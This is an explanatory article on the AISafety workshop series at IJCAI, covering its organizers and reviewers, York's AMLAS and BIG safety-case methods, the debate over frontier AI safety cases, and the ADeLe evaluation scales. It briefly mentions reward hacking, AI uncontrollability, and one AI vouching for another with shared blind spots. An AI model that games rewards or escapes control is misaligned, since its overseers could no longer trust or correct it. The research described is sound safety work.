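# The organizers and program committee of the AISafety workshops at IJCAI

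## The workshop series and the people who ran it

AISafety was a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence, held six times from 2019 to 2024 alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a large general conference on AI. A conference workshop is a small meeting of a day or two on one subject, with its own call for papers, reviewers and often proceedings. Researchers present early results there, or work that doesn't fit well in the main program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge sponsored the first AISafety. In CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), a note on a companion event that January, the centre had already said that it wanted such meetings to bring safety to the attention of the wider AI field and give safety researchers somewhere to publish.

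The organizing committee of a workshop plans the meeting, issues the call for papers, builds the program and edits the proceedings. The program committee reviews the submitted papers. Some series also have a steering committee, which AISafety first had in 2023. The senior members of a steering committee advise from year to year and leave others to run each edition.

The organizers came from fields that use the word "safety" differently. Some worked in safety engineering, the discipline of finding the hazards in a system and showing that their risk is acceptably low. Safety engineers often present their conclusions in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When that property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. Other organizers worked on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI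 models of the day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which the organizer Richard Mallah co-wrote, describes frontier systems as "capable of performing a wide range of tasks". That breadth makes it difficult to write an assurance case for them, because the argument must first specify the context.

In their 2019 call for papers, the AISafety organizers tried to address both concerns. They argued that the assumptions of traditional safety engineering are inadequate for machine-learning systems that act in the physical world with growing autonomy. They also wanted work connecting present hazards with those of future systems, "up to and including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Their list of topics included safety standards and certification, as well as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without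 doing what its designers wanted. The list barely changed until 2024, when the organizers added generative AI and large language models to the call.

### The organizers

Eight people ran the first edition in Macao in August 2019 and edited its papers (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, 2019). By 2024, fourteen people had served on the organizing committee.

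| Person | Affiliation at the time | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA, France (2019–20); ECSEL JU, Belgium (2021); KDT JU (2022–23); Chips JU (2024) | Organizer 2019–22, steering 2023–24 |
| Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool | Organizer 2019–24 |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | University of Hong Kong (2019–22); ETH Zurich (2023–24) | Organizer 2019–24 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València | Organizer 2019–22, steering 2023–24 |
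| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute, US | Organizer 2019–22, steering 2023–24 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | Organizer 2019–21 |
| Han Yu | Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Organizer 2019 |
| Freddy Lecue | Thales, Canada | Organizer 2019 |
| John McDermid | University of York | Organizer 2020–22, steering 2023–24 |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin, US | Organizer 2020–22, steering 2023–24 |
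| Gabriel Pedroza | CEA LIST, France (2021–22); ANSYS, France (2023–24) | Organizer 2021–24 |
| Andreas Theodorou | Umeå University (2023); Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (2024) | Organizer 2023, steering 2024 |
| Nikolaos Matragkas | CEA LIST | Organizer 2023 |
| Fabio Arnez | CEA LIST | Organizer 2024 |

CEA is the French atomic energy commission, and CEA LIST is its institute for digital systems. Espinoza's three later employers are the same organization, a European Union partnership for electronics and chips that changed its name twice. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

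Han Yu and Freddy Lecue left after one edition. John McDermid and Mauricio Castillo-Effen had replaced them by the 2020 call, which tilted the committee toward safety engineering. Castillo-Effen already knew the group through SafeAI, a workshop it had started in January 2019 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Castillo-Effen edited *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) with Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. On their website, the SafeAI organizers call AISafety a "sister" workshop, and for years the two committees had nearly the same members.

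The 2020 workshop was planned for that July in Yokohama. IJCAI moved to January 2021, but Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues still published *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* in July 2020, half a year before the meeting.

Gabriel Pedroza joined in 2021, the year Espinoza moved from the French institute CEA to Belgium, and was listed first among the editors from 2022. A CEA researcher was on the organizing committee of every edition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was still an editor in February 2022, when Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prepared *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)*, but is missing from the committee that AISafety announced for its July meeting in Vienna. The lists include no explanation.

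In 2023 the group separated its senior members, who became steering members, from the organizers who did the yearly work. SafeAI made the change first, for its February meeting, as its *Committees* page shows, and AISafety followed in August. AISafety's 2023 call listed five organizers and five steering members. The proceedings still listed everyone as an editor, so an editor's credit from 2023 or 2024 is weak evidence that someone ran that edition. Only Huang and Chen were on the organizing committee for all six editions.

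Some of the newer organizers had earlier contributed papers and reviews to the workshops. Theodorou presented a paper on driving dilemmas in 2019 and reviewed for SafeAI in 2021. Arnez published a paper in the 2020 proceedings with Espinoza as a co-author, reviewed for SafeAI in 2021, and appears in the AISafety call as an organizer of the 2024 edition.

The 2023 edition was also a merger with SafeRL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning that had been held at IJCAI in 2022. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding what it does, and researchers on safe reinforcement learning try to stop such a system from causing harm. According to Safe RL's *AI Safety* page, the two committees agreed that together they could offer "a more compelling programme". Each side kept its own committee, deadlines and handling of submissions, but they shared a schedule. SafeRL papers could also be published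 in the joint proceedings. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023*, edited by Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, therefore has fourteen editors, ten from AISafety and four from SafeRL (David Bossens of Southampton, Bettina Koenighofer of TU Graz, Sebastian Tschiatschek of Vienna and Anqi Liu of Johns Hopkins). The following year AISafety appeared under its own name alone.

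### From submission to debate

Authors could send a full technical paper, a shorter position paper or a one-page proposal for a talk. At least two members of the program committee read each paper. The review was single-blind, so authors did not know who their reviewers were. Reviewers could see the authors' names unless the authors chose to hide them. From 2020 the organizers invited papers that the main conference had rejected, and offered to look at the earlier reviews. Accepted papers went into CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online archive. In 2023 and 2024 authors could opt out of publication, and they had to attend in person.

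The organizers designed the sessions to encourage debate. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the format in *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*. A chair introduced the session and kept time, and each presenter had ten minutes. A discussant then critically reviewed the session's papers and debated them with the presenters and audience. Workshop papers often get only a few polite questions, so assigning someone to criticize them was a real addition.

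For the 2024 edition in Jeju, South Korea, the committee received 11 submissions and accepted 8. Earlier editions published more papers. The *AISafety@IJCAI* pages in the bibliography dblp list 21 for 2019, 16 for 2020 and 18 for 2021. The 2019 total includes 13 session papers, 7 posters and an invited paper by McDermid and two co-authors.

SafeAI drew far more submissions than AISafety and was harder to get into. *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports 44 submissions, of which the committee accepted 13 as full papers, 11 as posters and one as a talk. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 48 submissions, of which 17 (35%) became full papers and 11 became posters. SafeAI and AISafety had almost the same organizers and covered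 much the same questions, so the gap probably has more to do with the host conference, timing and travel than with subject.

The mix of papers also shifted toward engineering. In Macao in 2019, a session on reinforcement learning included a paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on penalizing an AI agent for side effects, and the next session was about self-driving cars. A separate session covered value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values people want it to have. In 2021, work on certifying AI for aircraft shared the program with Roman Yampolskiy's *Uncontrollability of Artificial Intelligence*. By 2024 the papers were about robustness, privacy, detecting machine-written text and coping with hardware errors. Pedroza and colleagues announced a particular focus on reinforcement learning that year, but neither reinforcement learning nor value alignment appears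 in any of the eight titles. The keynotes covered aviation rules and certification, and Confiance.ai, a French research program on trustworthy AI. Eight papers are a small sample, though, and the call for papers still included AGI.

### The reviewers

The 2024 program committee had 41 members, grouped below by employer. Francesca Rossi listed both IBM and the University of Padova and is counted under IBM.

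| Sector | Members | Where they worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University | 14 | York (3), Imperial College London, Cambridge, Sorbonne and others |
| Public laboratory or research institute | 12 | CEA LIST (3), Fraunhofer (2), NASA Ames, TNO and others |
| Chip, software or electronics company | 8 | NVIDIA (2), Huawei (2), IBM (2), Intel, ANSYS |
| Carmaker or car supplier | 4 | Audi, BMW, Renault, DENSO |
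| Aerospace or defense company | 1 | Thales |
| Other company | 2 | Frazer-Nash Consultancy, Arquimea |

The committee had more members from aerospace and defense than the single entry suggests, because NASA Ames, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the US Naval Postgraduate School each had a member too. Twenty-nine of the 41 members worked in Europe. Nobody on the list came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Most members worked on putting AI into cars or aircraft, or tested it for people who did, so a paper on controlling a future AI system would have gone to reviewers who usually worked on other problems. The best-known members include Rossi, who works on AI ethics and had co-written a paper at the 2019 workshop, the roboticist Raja Chatila, and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial. Lomuscio works on verification, or showing by proof or systematic testing that a system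 meets a stated property.

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, who argues that advanced AI cannot be controlled, were on the program committees of the sister workshop, SafeAI, in 2021 and 2023. Krakovna, of Google DeepMind, was on the 2021 committee. Neither Russell nor Yampolskiy reviewed for the 2024 AISafety workshop, but Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote four papers in the 2021 AISafety proceedings.

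### The AI Safety Landscape

The organizers' most ambitious project was a map of the field called the AI Safety Landscape, to which they gave the whole second day in Macao. They complained that people working on AI safety had no common vocabulary and no agreed list of what the subject contains. In *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides from February 2020, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues proposed to gather the leaders of existing efforts and seek consensus on the subfields and the needs, practices and gaps in each. They wanted to restrict the map to generally accepted knowledge, meaning knowledge that applies to most AI safety problems. They planned to produce workshop reports first, and the map might later grow into a body of knowledge, a reference work setting out what practitioners should know.

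The organizers meant to align their map of AI safety with those others had already drawn. The Future of Life Institute had a survey of research topics, York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme was compiling a body of knowledge for engineers, and DeepMind had divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance. Mallah worked at the Future of Life Institute and McDermid at the York programme, so the committee had direct contact with two of the three groups.

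The Macao meeting aimed only for a preliminary agreement on scope, a simple set of top-level categories and a plan for next steps. Invited speakers pitched the proposed dimensions of the map, and panels discussed them. McDermid was among the speakers, according to the University of York's *AI Safety 2019* page.

The second meeting took place on February 6, 2020, at Bloomberg's offices, the day before SafeAI met in New York. Participants leaned toward making an interactive online tool but didn't decide whether it would be a wiki. They listed AI researchers, safety engineers, regulators, policy-makers, journalists and the general public as possible users, and wanted each group to have its own entry point. They also noted that the draft categories left out policy and governance, and that ethics might need its own category. Part of the discussion was about whether the usual methods of risk assessment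 work at all for systems with so many unknowns, or whether engineers would have to study machines as behavioral scientists study animals and people.

Espinoza and colleagues recorded arguments for and against putting AGI on the map, but no decision. The argument for including it was that many of its problems, such as value alignment and explainability, also arise in existing systems. The argument against was that AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its dangers would not appear until much more powerful systems existed, so covering them would be less useful to an engineer or regulator with a product to approve. Hernández-Orallo seems to have wanted the whole range covered, since the subtitle of the two-page *AI Safety Landscape* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) runs from "short-term specific system engineering to long-term artificial general intelligence". In August 2020, *Exploring AI Safety in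 Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) proposed measuring generality, capability and control as quantities, which would make the difference between narrow and general AI a matter of degree. The case for leaving AGI out was reasonable in early 2020, but it depended on general systems staying far from the market, and by 2024 the organizers were asking for papers on how to safeguard large language models.

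At the end of the New York meeting, people from more than a dozen organizations offered to contribute. The organizers expected the main support to come from York's program, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and DEEL, a French-Canadian research project on dependable AI. They planned to release a specification document within a couple of months, covering the project's governance, a plan for sustaining it, the form of the map and the revised categories. They also planned a third meeting in Japan.

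The specification does not seem to have appeared. The 2020 proceedings have a session named after the Landscape, but its only paper, by McDermid and Yan Jia, proposes a "collaborative model" of AI safety. The organizers invited position papers for the Landscape in 2019 and 2020, but not in the 2021 call.

There may have been a successor. A directory of standards bodies has an entry from October 2021, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021), for a group building an online, interactive "consensus-based knowledge base" divided into subareas. This is very close to what participants at the New York meeting asked for. The entry lists no people and doesn't mention the workshops, so the connection is only a good guess.

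The workshops continued for years after the organizers dropped the Landscape from their calls for papers. The most recent edition with published proceedings was held in Jeju on August 4, 2024. It is unclear whether the organizers have ended the series or paused it.

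## Safety engineers: John McDermid, Huáscar Espinoza and Mauricio Castillo-Effen

John McDermid, a software safety engineer at the University of York, co-wrote the invited paper for the first AISafety workshop and joined the organizers a year later. He had published on software for safety-critical systems since at least 1991. By 2019 he was running York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, funded by the university and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, and he later became director of its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy.

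dblp lists the invited paper as "Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems", by McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli. It starts from a weakness in ordinary safety cases. Engineers write most of the argument before a system goes into service, from their picture of how it will behave. An autonomous system can depart from that picture once it is operating. McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed to use machine learning to produce evidence for the safety case, so that engineers could keep updating the argument as the system's behavior changed.

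In *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues say that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need extra methods, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. York's best-known method of that kind is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems).

### AMLAS, from a pedestrian crossing to a trained model

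Hawkins, Paterson and four colleagues wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) within the programme that McDermid directed. McDermid was not a co-author, but the guidance takes one of its main ideas, the "semantic gap", from an earlier paper he co-wrote. The semantic gap is the difference between what people implicitly want from a component and the requirements that engineers manage to write down. It widens when a machine takes over a judgment that a driver or doctor used to make.

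One example in the guidance is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The hazard is that the car hits someone its software failed to detect. In the first stage of AMLAS, engineers decide what the pedestrian detector must do to control that risk, without mentioning machine learning yet. When the car is 50 meters away, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing and locate them correctly. If another part of the car can also find pedestrians, the requirements on the detector can be less strict.

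The second stage turns the requirement into numbers, because engineers can't train a neural network on the word "correctly". The box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. The model must locate a feature to within 5 pixels and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose. Engineers then use expert review or simulation to check that the numbers still express the original intent. These figures are only illustrations. AMLAS doesn't set a general level of acceptable risk, and a real project takes its own from standards, stakeholders or the record of an existing system.

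The third stage concerns data. The camera positions in the training images have to match those on the car, and the images should cover sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and street lighting. People labeling the images need a rule for marking a pedestrian's position, such as using the edge of the body closest to the road. Full coverage is rarely possible. For a model that recognizes 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction already give 16,856 combinations, so engineers have to look for the gaps and justify the ones they leave.

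They also divide the data into three sets. Developers build models with one and test them with another. A separate team collects the third to break the model, and the developers never see it. If they saw those images, they could train a model to get those cases right without fixing the general weakness.

In the fourth stage, the developers train and test the detector. If it does badly in bright sunlight, they may have to go back and collect more sunny images. In the fifth stage, the independent team tests the chosen model and may add mathematical proofs about it. Hawkins and colleagues are cautious about proofs that nobody can translate into road conditions. For example, a proof that a network's answer for one image holds when pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little help in predicting how well the network will work in rain.

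Finally, the engineers put the model into the car and design the car to tolerate the model's mistakes. The software can count a pedestrian as present if the detector finds one in most of the recent frames, so a single miss does no harm. If the safety case assumes daylight, the car must measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark. That safeguard works only if the driver is paying attention, and the guidance warns elsewhere about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much.

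At each stage the engineers fill in a template argument with their own evidence. Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, count 34 pieces of evidence in the whole process. The completed templates support one claim, that the component meets its assigned safety requirements in a stated environment. The engineers assume those requirements are right, and the safety case for the whole car has to support that assumption. McDermid did co-write York's method for that larger argument, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) updated in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*.

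Engineers have applied AMLAS outside York's examples. Borg and colleagues built a safety case for the machine-learned part of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page also lists an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis and a satellite that detects wildfires. The wildfire service had to locate a fire to within 200 meters, alert the emergency services within three hours of its start and identify 95% of the active fires its instrument captured. The space company Craft Prospect first tried the method on a simulated version of such a mission.

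Method and practice have both developed since 2021. Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and three co-authors published a refereed account, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, in 2025. The original guidance was mainly for supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to reinforcement learning, where two of the stages are harder to separate. The reward developers choose during training affects which situations the system explores, and therefore the data.

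These cases are good evidence that engineers can follow the method through to a complete argument, but they don't show whether systems with such an argument have fewer accidents. Safety cases in general have the same problem. British nuclear regulation adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Yet in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, including McDermid as last author, concede that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation. They also acknowledge that a safety case can turn into paperwork, a danger identified in the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan.

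### Upstream and downstream

AMLAS depends on knowing the environment, the system and the task in which a machine learning model will be used. The developer of a large language model doesn't know these for most of the model's future uses. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) ask whether safety work on general models and safety work on specific applications can inform each other.

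They use "downstream safety" to mean the engineering tradition of judging a system in its context of use. The same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it needs limits on the force it can apply because the residents are frail. In the factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach it. Engineers trace how faults lead to a hazard, working back from the hazard to its causes or forward from the failure of a single part. Then they add backups so that no single failure can cause harm.

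In upstream safety, frontier developers judge a model before anyone knows the context in which it will be used. Google DeepMind's early framework, for instance, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers test the model against such thresholds, hire experts to attack it and refine it in response. McDermid and colleagues know of no proposed underlying science for this work comparable to the causal analysis of faults.

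McDermid and colleagues think frontier developers should study how failures combine, as safety engineers do. Two safeguards give much less protection than they seem to if both can fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a common mode failure. McDermid's group applies this to "deference", a way of arguing that very advanced systems are safe, in which one AI vouches for another. If both models learned from the same data, they may have the same blind spots. The objection is strong, and it holds whatever people use the models for.

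Engineers could learn from upstream testing how general-purpose models tend to go wrong. McDermid and colleagues want to sort those findings into "deviation classes" and use them as prompts in a hazard study. One class might be distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike its training data. An engineer would then ask whether a car trained in France will misread German road signs, and whether a mistake would put it on an unsafe path. They call the idea speculative and say it would need new tools, because people can't do such analysis by hand at the scale and speed of general-purpose AI.

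McDermid and colleagues' own paper gives a good reason to doubt that an argument tied to a known context can carry over to a model with open-ended uses. Car standards allow engineers to analyze a part without knowing where it will go, and one of the three had advised on doing this for an electric motor. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle. Covering even these few arrangements was harder than analyzing an actual design, and nobody could list a chatbot's uses in the same way.

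The method does apply once someone builds the model into a product with a definite job, such as planning voyages for a ship. For direct use by the public, McDermid and colleagues instead propose dividing responsibility among regulators. Maritime regulators would oversee ships, while national AI regulators would oversee direct uses and dangers that span industries, such as every transport booking system failing at once. This proposal assigns responsibility for the open-ended uses but doesn't explain how anyone would show that they are safe.

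### The BIG Argument and the dispute over frontier safety cases

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument is York's attempt to fit both kinds of safety into one structure. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. The next level is an argument about the whole system in its setting, which rests on arguments about the AI models inside it. AMLAS supplies the argument for models with a specific purpose. A separate module covers general-purpose models, using evidence from capability tests, outside audits and attacks by experts. Engineers can link the two when a specialized model builds on a general one.

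Habli and colleagues write that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm "on its own". For a model to help with a biological weapon, a person must have the intent and the materials. This fairly describes how the harm would come about, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model to millions of strangers. The context is then society at large, which the developer can describe only in general terms, so most of the safety argument still has to come from the module for general-purpose models.

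Others had already started on that part. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe sixteen arguments a developer might use and rate each for practicality, strength and how well it would apply to very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect early cases to rely on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but expect this argument to stop working as models improve. McDermid and colleagues doubt that it works even for current models, because testers can't see enough of a model's workings to be sure what it is unable to do.

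The sharpest criticism from York came later, when Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argued in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have dropped much of the practice. Engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. In frontier AI safety cases, developers mostly argue that tests at release found nothing unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence.

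This part of the engineering tradition transfers best to AI, because a developer can record decisions about training data, model design and management without knowing how customers will use the model. But aerospace engineers generally know why a design choice makes a failure less likely, while AI developers are often less sure how a training choice will affect behavior, so a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence for AI than for aircraft.

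Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more basically that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is meant for gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They accept that the criticism would be fair if the document were written to confirm a decision already made.

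York's researchers also disagree about "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues had suggested that a second team write one to argue against the developer's safety case, and McDermid, Jia and Habli liked the idea. Feakins, Habli (who co-wrote both papers) and Morgan point out that safety authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, had reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors had meant them to replace safety cases. An independent team arguing the opposite side still seems useful when so much about a model is uncertain, but supporters of the idea can't cite the engineering record in its favor.

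The argument is relevant outside York because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both made safety cases part of their safety frameworks. McDermid was also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report 2026, part of a series of expert reviews of general-purpose AI. Feakins and colleagues note that the series has taken its definition of a safety case from Clymer's and Buhl's groups.

### Huáscar Espinoza

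Huáscar Espinoza researched how to make assurance cheaper to repeat. Before joining CEA, he worked at Tecnalia, a research institute in the Basque Country, and in 2016 he co-wrote the paper that introduced AMASS, a European project on certifying software-controlled machines. Certification is expensive partly because engineers start again whenever a product changes or moves to another industry. The AMASS partners wanted to connect each claim in an assurance case to a model of the system's design, so that after a change engineers could recheck only the affected claims and reuse the rest. They also wanted to handle safety and security together, since a fix for one can harm the other. Reuse is difficult because evidence from one setting may not hold in another, as McDermid found with the electric motor.

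In 2018 Espinoza helped start WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering at SAFECOMP, a conference for safety engineers. AISafety, which brought safety engineering to AI researchers, began a year later. At CEA, Espinoza worked with Fabio Arnez and others on a paper they presented at AISafety 2020. It compares ways for a neural network in a self-driving car to estimate its uncertainty. A car could use such an estimate to slow down or ignore a doubtful reading, which is the kind of safeguard the last stage of AMLAS calls for. But many of the methods need extra computing power and memory and add delay, and a moving car has little time to react.

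In 2021 Espinoza left research for ECSEL JU, now Chips JU, which had funded AMASS. Chips JU runs competitions for research money and monitors the winning projects. For 2025, it planned four calls for proposals in electronic components and systems, with a combined budget of up to €231 million.

### Mauricio Castillo-Effen

Mauricio Castillo-Effen was the only organizer from industry listed on the opening slides of SafeAI (2020). He worked on assured autonomy at the Advanced Technology Laboratories of Lockheed Martin, the American aerospace and defense company. Assured autonomy means building self-directed machines together with evidence that they will behave acceptably.

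Castillo-Effen helped edit the papers of the first SafeAI workshop. Its dblp page, *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*, lists the planning and operation of autonomous systems as the first paper session. Papers there dealt with the side effects of planning from a simplified model of the world and with robust motion planning, both practical problems for a company that builds autonomous aircraft. McDermid and colleagues explain that the company developing a system usually does the safety analysis itself, because the analysts need to see the design, and independent reviewers check the work.

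## Measuring and verifying AI: José Hernández-Orallo, Xiaowei Huang and Xin Cynthia Chen

Much of the evidence in an assurance case for an AI model consists of test results. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure natural and artificial intelligence, thinks engineers can conclude very little from the usual kind of test.

Developers normally run a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and publish the share it gets right. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper with Hernández-Orallo as last author, describes the problems with this method. The model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 79.8% on a mathematics competition for American school students. That average can't be used to predict whether the model will solve a particular problem from the same competition, and it is even less useful for predicting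 results on a different test. It depends on the questions as much as on the model, so adding harder questions lowers it. It also doesn't explain why a model fails. For example, a model may get a "reasoning" question wrong because it doesn't know the chemistry.

### Rating questions and models on the same scales

Zhou and colleagues' alternative is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one demand a question can place on whoever answers it. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

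Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. The levels are rough, because the team has not yet calibrated them against real populations. The paper suggests level 4 for the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to realize that Sally will look for her marble where she left it. That example fits the rule badly, because most children can do this by about the age of five.

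OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, because people would have taken far too long to do it. Five of the authors rated a sample by hand, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good.

The researchers then give a model all the questions and plot its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. Because a question that needs little arithmetic may still be hard for another reason, they keep only the questions at each level on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the results, and the level at which the model succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale. The 18 abilities together are its profile. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Earlier methods borrowed from psychological testing gave results that changed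 whenever researchers added other models to the comparison, but an ADeLe profile uses only the model's own answers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 94% of questions right at level 2 of quantitative reasoning, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. Its ability is 4. On a test with 90 questions at level 2 and 10 at level 5, it would score about 87%. If the proportions were reversed, it would score about 27%, though its ability would be the same. Now suppose its ability in applied knowledge, which includes law, is only 2. It will probably fail a tax question that demands level 3 in quantitative reasoning and level 4 in applied knowledge. The profile explains the failure, since the model can do the sums but lacks the legal knowledge.

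Real results have gaps just as wide. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's output) scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning, GSM8K, and 13.3% on another, OlymMATH Hard. Its abilities on the three reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K questions typically demand 2 at most, while OlymMATH Hard questions demand around 4 and sometimes 5. Researchers who disagree about whether language models can reason have often used tests of very different difficulty.

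Many benchmarks also measured something other than their stated subject. The questions in a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning, for example, differed mainly in how much applied and social-science knowledge they required.

### Predicting the next answer

The team trained a small statistical classifier for each of 15 language models to predict whether the model would answer a new question correctly. The inputs were the question's 18 ratings and the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing. They compared these classifiers with two alternatives that used the question's text. One was a Llama model fine-tuned to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words.

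The measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Coin-flipping scores 0.5. These are the averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From tasks used in training | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
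| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings are no more accurate than the fine-tuned model, but they take much less computing to use once GPT-4o has rated the questions. Training with them took four seconds on a laptop chip, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. The ratings are more accurate on unfamiliar questions, which is the case that matters to someone about to deploy a model.

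However, the averages hide weaker results for strong models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists each model separately. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.826 and the fine-tuned Llama 0.740. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, the scores were almost the same, at 0.710 and 0.704. The team attributes the weaker predictions for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions. That is plausible, but reasoning models are now the norm, so the team still has to show that the method works well on the systems people use.

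Microsoft's *ADeLe* page gives the method's accuracy on new tasks as about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is probably the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is a different measure from accuracy and doesn't cover new tasks.

The most serious limitation is the age of the models. The newest in the *Nature* paper are o1 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and o1 already answered 84% of the questions correctly. Current models would fail few of the questions, leaving little data for drawing a curve. Zhou and colleagues plan to extend the scales by applying a second rubric to questions that reach the top of the first. The rubrics also cover only text, and the method predicts only whether an answer will be right.

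What a model tends to do can differ from what it is able to do, and the tendency may matter more for safety. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on the scales to measure these tendencies. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses the ratings to choose smaller test sets that cost less to run.

### The 2024 reliability study

Hernández-Orallo's group had already drawn wide attention with *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, all released between 2020 and 2023 and now outdated. They asked questions about addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing, each phrased in 15 ways. They also had people judge how hard the questions were and check the models' answers.

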